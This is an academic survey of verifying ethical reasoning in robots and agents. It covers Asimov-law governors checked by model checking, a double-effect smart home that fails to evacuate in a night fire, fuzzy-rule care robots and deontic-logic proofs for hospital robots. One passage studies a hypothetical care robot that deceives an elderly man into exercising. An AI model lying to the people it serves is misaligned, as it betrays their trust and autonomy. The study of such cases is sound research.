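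The robot's controller sends the governor tasks such as "walk to object B". A simulator predicts where each task would leave the robot and the person. If every task would let the person get too close to danger, the governor calls a planner, which proposes three points where the robot could intercept the person. The simulator tests these too, and the governor chooses from all the tasks and points. A log records each choice and the reasons for it.

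Dennis and Fisher describe earlier versions of the robot, which combined their measurements in a weighted sum. Bremner and colleagues replaced the sum with a governor that compares tasks law by law, because a single total is hard for people to interpret and arbitrary numbers give a model checker far too many states to explore.

The laws are Isaac Asimov's, from his science fiction:

1. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm.
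2. It must obey people's orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws of robotics as a test code of ethics because the laws are simple and well known, but they say plainly that the laws are not a workable ethics for machines. For example, the laws do not determine which of two people a robot should save.

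The First Law is measured by how far the person is from danger, the Second by how far the robot is from the place it was ordered to reach, and the Third by how far the robot is from danger. Each measurement has a threshold, and two tasks that both meet it count as equal under that law. The governor compares tasks under the First Law, moves to the Second only if they are equal, and moves to the Third only if they are still equal. If the tasks are equal under all three laws, the governor chooses the shorter walk when the person is close to danger, because a walking robot may fall over. When the person is not close to danger, it chooses to reach the interception point early and wait, which leaves a margin for error.

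### Five experiments with walking robots

The researchers used two NAOs, small humanoid robots, in a 3 m by 2.5 m arena. One was the ethical robot and the other stood in for a person. A "dangerous" object, A, and a safe one, B, were at the far end.

In the first experiment, the person stood still and the ethical robot had A as its goal, though nobody had ordered it there. It went to B instead to protect itself. In the second, the person ordered the robot to go to A, and it obeyed despite the danger.

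In the third experiment, the person walked towards A while the robot's goal was B. The governor evaluated five tasks, which were moving to either of the two objects or to one of three interception points. Two of the interception points would keep the person safe, and the governor selected the one that left the robot further from danger. The person stopped when the robot came near, and the robot went on to B. The fourth experiment was the same except that the person had ordered the robot to go to A. The robot intercepted the person first and then carried out the order.

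These four experiments left out the tie-breakers. The fifth included them and used a smaller danger zone. In that experiment, the robot chose an interception point where it would have longer to wait.

Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each experiment and describe it as representative of several. These trials show how the system behaves, but they don't provide a success rate to compare with the 33 runs with e-pucks.

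### Supplying every answer the simulator could give

The model checking leaves out the arena, the robot's body and the simulator. An artificial environment takes the simulator's place. With two tasks, t₁ and t₂, the check runs as follows:

1. The environment tells the governor that both tasks are available. It may or may not add that the person is close to danger.
2. The governor asks which task is better under the First Law. The environment answers "t₁", "t₂" or "neither".
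3. The governor gets answers of the same kind for the Second and Third Laws. For the tie-breaker, the environment always names one task.
4. The governor selects a task, and AJPF tests whether the choice satisfies the property.
5. AJPF goes back to the last answer, changes it and runs the governor again, until it has tried every combination.

Write better₁(x, y) for "x is better than y under the First Law", and similarly for the others. The three properties are then:

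G (B current(t₁) → ¬better₁(t₂, t₁))

G ((B current(t₁) ∧ better₂(t₂, t₁)) → better₁(t₁, t₂))

G ((B current(t₁) ∧ better₃(t₂, t₁)) → (better₁(t₁, t₂) ∨ better₂(t₁, t₂)))

These formulas follow Bremner and colleagues' explanation, because their printed versions of the first and third mix up the tasks or the laws. The first formula means the governor never selects a task if the other is better under the First Law. The second means it accepts a worse result under the Second Law only if the other task is worse under the First. The third means it puts the robot in more danger only if the other task is worse under the First or Second Law.

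Together, the formulas rule out every choice between two tasks that is wrong under the laws. If t₂ were the better task, it would do better under the first law on which the two differ, and one of the formulas would then fail. The four properties reported for Ethan did not rule out all such choices.

With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each property took 43 to 52 seconds to check. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the check after a week. Three tasks form three pairs, so each law has 3³ = 27 possible sets of answers. Only 13 of these rank the tasks consistently from best to worst, with ties allowed. The rest are inconsistent. For example, t₁ may be better than t₂, t₂ better than t₃, and t₃ better than t₁, so that no task is best and the governor may select nothing. AJPF soon found a counterexample of this kind when the researchers checked whether the governor eventually selects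 a task.

They then restricted the environment by assuming that if t₁ is better than t₂ under a law, and t₂ is better than t₃, then t₁ is better than t₃. This leaves 19 sets of answers per law, made up of the 13 consistent orderings and six in which one task beats another and the third ties with both. They also assumed that the governor's overall comparison of the tasks never forms a cycle. With these assumptions, AJPF verified all three properties, and also that the governor always selects a task. The model had 1,708,076 states, over 1,400 times as many as with two tasks, and each of the three properties took between 64 and 76 hours to verify.

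### What the governor takes on trust

The simulator runs online, about once a second, and it can be wrong. As with Ethan, such errors do not invalidate the offline check as long as the simulator's outputs fit the check's assumptions. A run-time monitor could detect outputs that violate them.

In the third experiment, the simulator's estimates of the robots' walking times were wrong, so the ethical robot reached the person from the side instead of waiting in their path. Frequent replanning made up for the error. Errors in the simulator's assumptions about people would be harder to correct. It models a person as walking straight to an object, not knowing which objects are dangerous, and stopping when the robot comes within half a metre. The robot would get in the way of a technician going to repair a dangerous machine, and someone in a hurry might step round it, yet the governor would satisfy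 every verified property in both cases.

The check does not cover the thresholds either. In the manuscript of the 2019 paper, the definition that turns distances into "better" and "worse" is reversed, so the task that leaves the person nearer to danger counts as better. The surrounding text and the experiments suggest that this is only a misprint. But if the program contained the same mistake, the robot would steer people towards danger and AJPF would not detect the error, because the environment supplies the "better" and "worse" judgements without measuring any distances.

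A robot that dithers could also pass the check, because the properties concern one decision at a time. It can make the best choice at every moment, given its latest predictions, and still arrive too late. The 2019 experiments had only one person at risk, so they did not repeat the test that the e-pucks failed 14 times. Dennis and Fisher add that the check did not validate the preferences themselves.

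### Ten tasks

A robot choosing among ten tasks could still run the governor, which would need at most 90 comparisons. Checking it beforehand is the hard part. The table gives the number of cases for the three laws, without the tie-breaker.

| Tasks | Sets of answers per law | Consistent orderings per law | Combinations of orderings for three laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 2,197 |
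| 4 | 729 | 75 | 421,875 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 541 | about 158 million |
| 10 | about 3 × 10²¹ | 102,247,563 | about 10²⁴ |

If the checking time grew in proportion to the last column, four tasks would take about a year and a half. Bremner and colleagues note that AJPF is slow here because it is a program model checker, yet it loses the benefit of program model checking because it checks only a model of the Python code. A faster checker might manage four or five tasks. With ten tasks, it would still have more than 10¹⁷ cases to check, even if it skipped those that differ only in how the tasks are labelled.

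The problem already affects the robot they built. When it rescued the person, its governor was choosing among five tasks, three added by the planner and two suggested by the controller. The exhaustive check covered only up to three tasks. They argue that this is enough because the planner adds three, but that count leaves out the controller's two.

A short argument can extend the two-task check to larger cases, such as ten tasks. The governor selects a task only if it beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison. The two-task check covers every possible answer to such a comparison, so none of the other nine tasks can be better under the laws, assuming the code does compare the chosen task with all of them. Showing that some task always wins also requires ruling out circular comparisons, and Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs of this from basic assumptions about objects in space.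 The assurance for ten tasks would therefore rest partly on a proof.

Engineers could instead limit the robot to three tasks at a time. The governor would then stay within what AJPF has checked, but another component would first have to discard seven of the ten tasks, and it might discard the only one that keeps the person safe.

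## A smart home that would not evacuate, and what model checking showed about its rules

Dennis and Fisher describe a case in which correctly applied rules led to a terrible decision, a possibility that the check on Asimov's laws in the robot's governor did not cover. They were developing software for a smart home that could turn on the lights and try to evacuate the residents. They expected the house to do both if a fire broke out after dark, but the software classed this as impermissible and the residents were not evacuated. This happened because the developers had given "the lights are on" a small penalty to represent the use of resources.

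The software followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for judging actions that have both good and bad effects. The agent must intend some good effect and no bad one. It must not use a bad effect as a means to a good one, and the good must outweigh the bad overall. A theorem prover described later in this report applies the same doctrine.

### HERA and the causes of harm

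The reasoning came from HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. HERA can judge the same action by several ethical principles, including utilitarianism and double effect. Its developers argue that an action is more likely to be widely acceptable if several principles permit it, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a person when the principles disagree.

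The principles disagree even about small domestic matters. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a house that could turn on a video game just before Christmas, when a mother has not yet wrapped her presents. Playing is bad for the child but keeps the child quiet. Utilitarianism favours turning on the game, because the mother will then enjoy her favourite television show. A Kantian principle favours turning on the game and reminding her about the presents, because the wrapping benefits the child. The principle of double effect favours doing nothing, because both other options use a bad effect to get a good one.

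Martin Mose Bentzen had worked out a formal version of double effect in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), where he applied it to a dilemma from Winfield's robot research. In the form that Dennis and Fisher use, a model is a tuple ⟨A, B, C, F, I, u, W⟩:

- A is the set of actions.
- B is the set of background facts, such as whether there is a fire.
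- C is the set of consequences.
- F is a set of mechanisms, one for each consequence, which state when that consequence occurs. They must not be circular.
- I lists the consequences that the agent intends by each action.
- u gives each action, fact and consequence a number, its utility. Bad things have negative numbers.
- W is the set of options. Each option fixes the background facts and what the agent does.

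Double effect also needs a definition of "cause", because it treats a harmful means differently from a harmful side effect. HERA uses a but-for test, in which x is a cause of y, written x ⇝ y, if both occur and y would not have occurred without x. HERA sets x to false and recomputes everything else. If x is a consequence, HERA also removes its mechanism so that x stays false. If y becomes false, x was a cause of y.

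Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that wants the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. His false belief (valued at −1) motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (+5). Without the false belief he would not exercise or become healthy, so the robot is using something bad as a means to something good. The principle of double effect therefore forbids the lie, while utilitarianism permits it.

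The but-for test can also give surprising results. In another example, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person into the sea. The double-effect reasoner permits this because the biggest person would have drowned anyway, so throwing them overboard is not a but-for cause of their death.

HERA has its own small model checker, which takes a causal model and a principle written as a formula. It determines whether an action is permissible and which conditions the action meets or breaks. This is a very simple form of checking M ⊨ φ, because the model has no sequence of states to explore. A robot can run the check whenever it has to make a decision, but the result covers only the current situation and doesn't show how the robot would behave in others.

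### Juno and changing contexts

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues put HERA inside an agent program called Juno to check behaviour across many situations. They also had to deal with the fact that the value of an outcome depends on the circumstances. For example, people generally need to see in the evening, but not when they are asleep.

Juno has a default ethical model and a list of contexts. Each context pairs a condition, such as "it is night", with changes to the default. In one example, being able to see has a utility of 10 by default. The night context reduces this to 0 and gives being awake a utility of −1. Juno repeats the following cycle:

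1. It updates its beliefs from its sensors and draws simple inferences from them.
2. It returns to the default model and applies the changes for every context that now holds.
3. HERA works out which actions are permissible.
4. Juno selects a permissible action and carries it out. If there isn't one, it does nothing.

If two contexts can hold at the same time, they must not give different values to the same thing. Juno can then apply their changes in any order.

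Dennis and colleagues tested Juno on a house that could turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate. A utilitarian version did nothing on a normal day and turned on the lights in the evening. It also turned on the console if the children were noisy and a parent wanted to watch television or wrap presents. A Kantian version turned on the console only when the parent wanted to wrap presents.

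They built Juno in MCAPL, the framework used for Ethan, so the model checker AJPF could examine it offline. AJPF explored every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they could change. The property was

G (B fire → F D evacuate)

where D means that the agent has attempted an action. In words, whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. Dennis and colleagues proved this for the utilitarian and Kantian agents, but they report no result for double effect.

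The Kantian result depends partly on utilitarianism, because the Kantian reasoner only rules options out. On an evening when the children are quiet, it does not rank turning on the lights above evacuating the house, or the reverse. The developers therefore used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the options that the Kantian one permitted.

The property also requires only an attempt, so a house that sounded the alarm but left everyone in darkness would satisfy it.

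### The fire, condition by condition

Dennis and Fisher give a simplified model of the house with two actions, turn_lights_on and evacuation_attempt. With some names shortened, the mechanisms are:

lights_on := turn_lights_on

can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight

leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ can_see

safe := leave_house ∨ ¬danger

The model includes danger as a consequence but has no mechanism that causes it. In two talks, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* and *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023), Dennis had shown a fuller version in which a fire causes danger.

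The utilities are −1 for lights_on and 10 for safe. The paper lists no other utilities, so the calculation below uses 0 for the rest. The agent intends lights_on when it turns on the lights, and leave_house when it attempts an evacuation.

Suppose there is a fire at night and the agent considers taking both actions. The lights come on, the residents can see, they leave the house and they are safe. The table shows how the five conditions for permissibility apply to this option, counting the intended consequences of both actions.

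| Condition | Doing both during a fire at night | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | Neither action has a negative utility | Pass |
| 2. The agent intends nothing bad | It intends lights_on (−1) | Fail |
| 3. The agent intends something good | It intends only lights_on (−1) and leave_house (0) | Fail |
| 4. Nothing bad is a means to something good | lights_on (−1) ⇝ safe (10) | Fail |
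| 5. The total utility is positive | −1 + 10 = 9 | Pass |

Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4, and the but-for test confirms that the condition fails. If lights_on is false and its mechanism is removed, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lights are therefore a cause of the residents' safety, and they have a negative utility. The sizes of the utilities make no difference, so the result would be the same if the lights had a utility of −0.01 and safety had a utility of a million.

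As printed, though, the model also fails condition 2, because the agent intends the lights to be on, which has a negative utility, and condition 3, because the good result, safety, is not among the things it intends. Condition 3 would even prevent an evacuation in daylight, when the only intended consequence is leave_house, with a utility of 0. Condition 2 also has a minor inconsistency, since the text requires intended consequences to have a utility of at least zero and the formula requires more than zero, but the lights fail both versions.

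The problems with conditions 2 and 3 probably come from simplifying the example. In the 2021 paper, Juno derives each action's goals by finding which of the system's overall goals the action causes. In the paper's example, the only overall goal is the residents' safety. If the agent's intentions are derived the same way, doing both passes conditions 2 and 3, and a daytime evacuation passes all five. Condition 4 is then the only obstacle at night, as Dennis and Fisher say.

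The talks point to condition 2 instead. In them, Dennis summarises double effect as requiring a positive balance and no intended negative consequences, without mentioning means. The balance is positive, so under that summary only the requirement of no intended negative consequences could prevent the evacuation.

The other three options all fail condition 5. Turning on the lights alone has a total utility of −1. Attempting an evacuation in the dark has a total of 0, as does doing neither. Since no option is permissible, Juno does nothing, which is in effect one of the options it has just rejected. A utilitarian reasoner would turn on the lights and attempt the evacuation, because that option has the highest total.

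### Where to put the cost

The four people who wrote the 2021 paper could not agree on how to resolve the example. Dennis and Fisher say they are "moving to a belief" that resource use should be a further consequence of the lights being on. The repaired model would have an extra mechanism,

electricity_used := lights_on

with a utility of −1 for electricity_used and 0 for lights_on. If electricity_used is now made false, the lights stay on and everyone still escapes. The bad consequence has become a side effect, so condition 4 passes, and the total is still 9. An example in the 2021 paper had already attached the −1 to electricity consumed and not to the lights. But the printed model would still fail condition 3 unless safety were also listed as intended.

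This repair gives the right answer for the fire, but the same change would permit the care robot's lie. A modeller could give Mr Smith's false belief a utility of 0 and add "Mr Smith has been deceived" as a further consequence, with a utility of −1. Without the deception, he would still hold the belief and still exercise, so the lie would satisfy condition 4. If modellers can always assign a harm to a further consequence like this, the condition forbids very little. They need a reason to separate electricity use from the lights that does not also separate deception from false belief, and the but-for test cannot provide one.

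Another option would be to change the penalty for the lights during a fire. Juno already does this for leaving the house, which normally has a small penalty because people would rather stay in. During a fire, that penalty drops to 0. Without that change, leaving would itself be a bad means to safety, and the house would not evacuate even in daylight. Changing the penalty for the lights would solve this case but not others, such as a resident falling on a dark staircase.

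A more general solution would be to use negative utilities only for moral harms, not for ordinary costs. However, all of HERA's reasoners share one set of utilities, and without a negative utility for electricity use, the utilitarian reasoner would have no reason to leave the lights off during the day. A utility of -1 carries little weight for that reasoner, but it can be enough to make the double-effect reasoner rule out an evacuation.

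### Two kinds of property

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property, which correspond roughly to verification and validation. Proving a verification property, such as those of the robot's governor, shows that the reasoner implements its ethical theory correctly. Juno's verification property is that every action it performs, apart from doing nothing, is one that HERA has judged permissible, and the house that does not evacuate satisfies it. Dennis and colleagues derive this property from the steps of the cycle, without a search.

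Checking validation properties, like those for Ethan's choice of landing site, shows that the theory gives acceptable results in chosen scenarios with these particular inputs. For the smart home, Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that it always chose to evacuate in a fire, day or night, whatever the other background conditions. A fire at night is a counterexample for the double-effect agent. Dennis's talks also list "sanity checking" properties, which cover overriding safety concerns and legal constraints.

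Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as evidence that even a system with explicit rules needs the scenario checks. Some people argue that such a system is "correct by construction" once its stakeholders, the people with an interest in how it behaves, have read and approved the rules. But Dennis and Fisher had helped to write the smart home's rules and still did not foresee the result, because they had not fully grasped the conditions of double effect.

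Residents could easily make the same mistake. Each line of the model seems reasonable: lights use resources, people need light to find their way out, and safety matters ten times as much as the resources the lights use. Most residents would probably conclude from those numbers that the house will evacuate, and they would be right if it reasoned as a utilitarian. To find the problem, a resident would have to trace the chain from the lights to safety and then apply condition 4 to it, which a plain-English translation of the model would not do for them.

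This example shows that approval of the rules does not guarantee acceptable results. It is a single case from the developers' own work, so it does not indicate how often approved rules produce unacceptable results. Dennis and Fisher consider whether a more rigorous process for collecting people's values would help, but say that this is not always possible.

People still have to supply the right answer for each scenario. But they can decide that a burning house should be evacuated without understanding the doctrine of double effect, and they are much more likely to agree on that than on what utility to assign to electricity. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the scenario, because a model checker can vary every fact in the model, such as the time of day, but cannot add something the modeller left out, such as a staircase.

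These checks may also be useful after the house is in use. Dennis and colleagues expect residents to change the rules as their views change about, for example, how much time children should spend on video games. Trial and error might be acceptable for video game rules, but not for safety. If a change broke the evacuation property, the counterexample would show residents when the house would fail to evacuate.

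### A care robot's rules in a fuzzy Petri net

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) also separates verification from validation, but with a different kind of model. Its example is a care robot that brings medicine to a competent adult patient, who refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of physical harm, then chooses an action based on that risk.

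The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "severity is high" can be partly true, perhaps to degree 0.9. Each rule also has a certainty factor, which represents confidence in the rule. If a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the degree of its conclusion is the lowest degree among the conditions, multiplied by the certainty factor.

Dyoub and Lisi split the robot's six rules into twelve simpler ones and turn them into a Petri net, a diagram with circles for statements and bars for rules. When every statement a rule needs is marked true, the rule "fires" and marks its conclusion. A reachability graph then shows which combinations of marks can lead to which others, much as a model checker explores states.

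In their method, verification means searching this graph for structural errors:

- incompleteness, such as a rule with a condition that nothing can make true
- inconsistency, where rules lead to contradictory conclusions
- circularity, where rules depend on one another in a loop
- redundancy, where one rule repeats or is covered by another.

They report no errors of these kinds in the robot's rules.

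Validation compares the rules with a "referent", a model of what domain experts expect. The comparison revealed that the original rules left out the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. They accepted a refusal whenever the immediate risk was low, but the experts' rules also require the long-term consequences to be low. If those consequences are medium or high, the robot should try again later. Structural checks could not have found this omission, because the original rules were coherent without the missing factor.

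After adding the missing parts, Dyoub and Lisi ran two tests whose expected results were specified in the referent. In one, "severity is high" had degree 0.9 and "mental condition is bad" had degree 0.8, and the experts expected "risk is high" to exceed 0.7. Multiplying the lower degree, 0.8, by the rule's certainty factor of 0.9 gave 0.72, so the test passed.

In the other test, "severity is medium" had degree 0.9, while "mental condition is good" and "long-term consequences are medium" both had degree 0.8. The experts expected the degree of "try again later" to exceed 0.7, but it was 0.64. The paper concludes that the robot's model contains errors that need correcting.

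The error may be in the referent instead. The calculation of 0.64 includes the certainty factor of the rule that estimates the risk, but not that of the rule that chooses the action. Both are 0.8, so by the paper's formula the result should be 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512. Even if every input were completely true, the value for "try again later" could not exceed 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so no patient could pass this test. The revised model uses the same certainty factors as the referent, so the referent's rules are incompatible with the result it specifies.

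Verification is narrower here than in Dennis and Fisher's work. It checks whether the rules are consistent with one another, while theirs checks whether a program follows an ethical theory. A set of rules that always accepted a patient's refusal could therefore pass this check.

The validation steps are closer to the smart-home work. Running test cases is a form of scenario checking, but Dyoub and Lisi ran only two, while AJPF covered every combination of contexts in Juno. Comparing the robot's rules with the experts' rules is more like stakeholder approval and has the same weakness. Experts writing rules for the smart home might well have given the lights a small penalty too, and the two sets of rules would have matched. A test case with a fire at night would have revealed the problem, if an expert had thought to include one.

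## Hospital robots whose ethical code is tested by proof

The smart home's developers discovered what followed from their rules by checking scenarios. A proof can also reveal this, before anyone gives the rules to a robot. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose using proof this way for robots in hospitals and on battlefields. People would choose an ethical code and translate it into a deontic logic. The robots would then perform only actions that software can prove permissible in that logic.

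They argue for proof because a robot may pass every test and still fail the next time. They do not favor any ethical theory and would let a hospital combine them, such as utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and duty-based rules for mercy killing. Dyoub and Lisi count the group's work among the few attempts to formally evaluate an ethical machine.

### Two robots in intensive care

The example is set in 2020, which was then the future. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but likely to recover. Robot R2 looks after patient H2, who is in fair condition but needs a very expensive drug for extreme pain. The robots could do two harmful things:

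- term: R1 ends H1's life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists.
- delay: R2 gives H2 the drug late, to save the hospital money.

There are four candidate ethical codes. Under J, a harsh utilitarian code, R1 ought to end the life support. J\* adds that R2 ought to delay the drug. O (here the name of a code, not the obligation operator) requires R2 not to delay the drug, and O\* adds that R1 ought not to end the life support.

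Bringsjord and colleagues label the four possible outcomes with plus and minus signs instead of numbers, to avoid suggesting that outcomes must be measured as a utilitarian would.

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 continues life support | Best (+!!) | Bad (−) |
| R1 ends life support | Very bad (−!) | Worst (−!!) |

The overseers assume each ethical code in turn and have the software search for a proof that the best outcome follows. The best outcome follows only from the code O\*.

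### Horty's logic of choice

In standard deontic logic, the formula O p does not specify who ought to bring p about. For example, "It ought to be that H1 stays on life support" assigns no task to R1. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic from the STIT ("seeing to it that") family, which the philosopher John Horty published in 2001.

Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give a simplified version of its semantics. A moment of choice is a set of possible situations, which for the hospital are the four cells of the table. R1 chooses a row and R2 chooses a column, so neither robot can settle the outcome alone. Every combination of choices must be possible, which means that no agent can stop another from choosing. The logic then has two operators for each agent i:

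- [i]p, "i sees to it that p", is true if p holds in every situation that i's choice leaves open.
- ⊗ᵢp, "i ought to see to it that p", is true if p holds in every situation that any of i's best choices leaves open.

Horty's account is utilitarian because the value of outcomes determines which choices are best. Roughly, one choice beats another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in some cases. By the table's ranking, continuing life support is R1's better choice whether or not R2 delays the drug, and giving the drug on time is R2's better choice whatever R1 does. Horty's theory would therefore produce exactly the obligations in O\* when applied to this table.

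Bringsjord and colleagues enter each code as a premise, rather than deriving it as described above, and compare its result with the table. But whoever labelled the outcomes had already decided most of the ethical question, and did so without counting the five people waiting for organs. An overseer who did count them might label ending life support as part of the best outcome, and the same method would then reject O\*.

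Yuko Murakami supplied axioms for Horty's logic in 2004. They are sound, meaning that they prove only valid formulas, and complete, meaning that they prove all of them. Murakami also showed that the logic is decidable, so in principle a program can always determine whether a formula is valid. One central theorem is that "ought" implies "can":

⊗ᵢp → ◇[i]p

where ◇ means "it is possible that". Every agent has at least one best choice. If p holds whenever the agent makes a best choice, the agent can make one and so see to it that p. If the hospital has run out of H2's drug, R2 has no obligation to deliver it.

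In 2005, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded a version of this logic in Athena, a system for writing proofs that software can check. They used natural deduction, a style of proof in which the reasoner makes a temporary assumption, derives something from it and then withdraws it. Many automatic provers use resolution instead, but Bringsjord and colleagues say hardly anyone can read the proofs it produces. They want the hospital's staff to be able to follow the reasoning.

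### Deriving the best outcome

The proof for O\* uses the following premises:

O\* → O

O → ⊗₂¬delay

O\* → ⊗₁¬term

([1]¬term ∧ [2]¬delay) → best

⊗ᵢ⊗ᵢp → [i]p

The last premise is about obedience. It means that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to p, it does see to p. Bringsjord and colleagues call such double obligations "stringent". The derivation runs as follows:

1. Assume that O\* is in force.
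2. By modus ponens, O is in force too, so R2 ought not to delay the drug: ⊗₂¬delay.
3. By modus ponens again, R1 ought not to end life support: ⊗₁¬term.
4. Both obligations are stringent: ⊗₂⊗₂¬delay and ⊗₁⊗₁¬term.
5. By the obedience premise, both robots do as they ought: [2]¬delay and [1]¬term.
6. By the premise about outcomes, the best outcome follows.
7. Withdraw the assumption. This leaves O\* → best.

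Step 4 needs a justification. Bringsjord and colleagues treat stringent obligations as more demanding than ordinary ones such as being on time for a meeting, and they leave people to prove stringency with an interactive system. But every obligation is stringent under Lyon and van Berkel's definitions, because an agent's best choices are the same throughout a moment. An obligation that holds in one situation at that moment therefore holds in all of them, including those the agent ought to bring about.

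The obedience premise therefore amounts to ⊗ᵢp → [i]p, or "robots do whatever they ought to do". It resembles the principle O p → p, which standard deontic logic leaves out. Because obedience is a premise, the proof cannot show whether a robot would disobey its code. Someone has to establish that separately, for example by model checking the robot's program.

The same premises show what happens under the other codes:

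| Code | What the robots must do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | Very bad or worst, depending on R2 |
| J\* | R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug | Worst |
| O | R2 gives the drug on time | Best or very bad, depending on R1 |
| O\* | R1 continues life support and R2 gives the drug on time | Best |

Bringsjord and colleagues show that only O\* guarantees the best outcome. Their conclusion that the best outcome can be obtained only under O\* is too strong, because under O, R1 might continue the life support without being required to.

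A proof can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but showing that it does not follow requires a countermodel, a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In the countermodel for O, R2 gives the drug on time and R1 ends the life support. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the 2005 Athena work did not include a proof search that was guaranteed to stop, or a way to explain why a search had failed. They provide an algorithm that detects when it is repeating itself and always ends with either a proof or a countermodel.

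Their algorithm can determine which obligations an agent has, whether a planned choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil them all. They warn that such methods may be too slow for decisions in real time. Even without obligations, deciding validity in STIT logic with several agents is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can be fast in the worst case.

### What the overseers still have to supply

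The proof shows that the best outcome follows if the code is in force, the robots obey it and the premises about outcomes are true. Bringsjord and colleagues say that under O\* neither robot can commit a misdeed, but the code mentions only two actions, so R1 could give H1 the wrong drug without violating it. They acknowledge that a real code would have to classify every action open to the robots. They expect that such a code and the facts about the hospital would take no more than about four million formulas, which they think provers can handle quickly enough.

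They also expect provers to need help. In a talk called *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), Bringsjord says that people must assist "because machines are such dim reasoners". If the software cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and a team of people decides. This fallback is sensible when the action is ending someone's life support, but it could be harmful in R2's case. If R2 stops while people discuss whether to give the drug, H2 receives it late, which O\* forbids.

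A contradictory code creates a different problem. Suppose the hospital adopts O\* but forgets to withdraw J. R1 then ought to end the life support and ought not to end it. Horty's logic rules out such conflicts, so the premises are inconsistent, and in classical logic anything follows from inconsistent premises. A prover could derive both the best outcome and the worst from the two codes together, and an overseer who checked only for the best would approve them.

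### When someone has already broken a rule

A logic can also produce a contradiction from perfectly reasonable rules. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let s mean that Jones, a surgeon, performs a lifesaving operation, and let t mean that he tells the patient he will. With O as the obligation operator again, the puzzle has four sentences:

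1. O s: Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O¬t: if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: he doesn't operate.

All four sentences could easily be true in a real hospital. But an axiom of standard deontic logic turns sentence 2 into O s → O t, which together with sentence 1 gives O t. Sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t. Jones therefore both ought and ought not to tell the patient, which the logic does not allow.

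Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies once someone has broken another duty. Robots that work with people will need such duties because the people will do wrong even if the robots never do. Bringsjord and colleagues describe this as a problem for their method, since its two general conditions cover only robots that act permissibly and meet their obligations.

### Testing the logic and the code together

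*Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework for finding such faults before any agent uses a code. Its bottom layer contains the logic, its middle layer the ethical or legal theory, and its top layer examples and applications. Work on a higher layer may show that a lower one needs to change. The fault is in the code in the case of the hospital that forgot to withdraw J, and in the logic in Chisholm's puzzle.

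Building a separate prover for each deontic logic would take a lot of work, so LogiKEy translates them all into higher-order logic, for which good provers already exist. In higher-order logic, "for every" can range over properties and functions as well as over things such as robots. The translation treats a sentence as a property of possible worlds, which each world has if the sentence is true there. O p is then true in world w if p is true in every world that is ideal from the standpoint of w:

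∀v (Rwv → p(v))

where Rwv means that v is ideal from the standpoint of w. If every world has at least one ideal world, O p and O¬p can never both be true, which is the principle that Chisholm's sentences violate. Users can go on writing O p, because the software does the translation in the background.

The main tool is Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that can call on many automatic provers and includes two model finders, Nitpick and Nunchaku. Provers search for proofs, and model finders search for countermodels, usually by trying small sets of worlds. A code is consistent if a model finder finds a situation in which all its rules are true, and inconsistent if a prover derives a contradiction from them.

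Higher-order logic is undecidable, so sometimes neither tool finds anything. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often did not hinder their experiments. The translation of a simple deontic formula may fall within a decidable part of higher-order logic, and the provers pass such problems to specialised solvers.

One of the logics they translated is Lennart Åqvist's system E. It has conditional obligations, written O(q/p) and read "q is obligatory, given p". Such an obligation is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. System E can express Chisholm's sentences as O(s), O(t/s), O(¬t/¬s) and ¬s.

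A model with two worlds makes all four sentences true. In the better world, Jones operates and tells the patient. In the worse one, which is the actual world, he does neither. He operates in the best world overall, tells the patient in the best world where he operates, and says nothing in the best world where he doesn't operate. The sentences are therefore consistent in system E, and a model finder can establish this by finding these two worlds.

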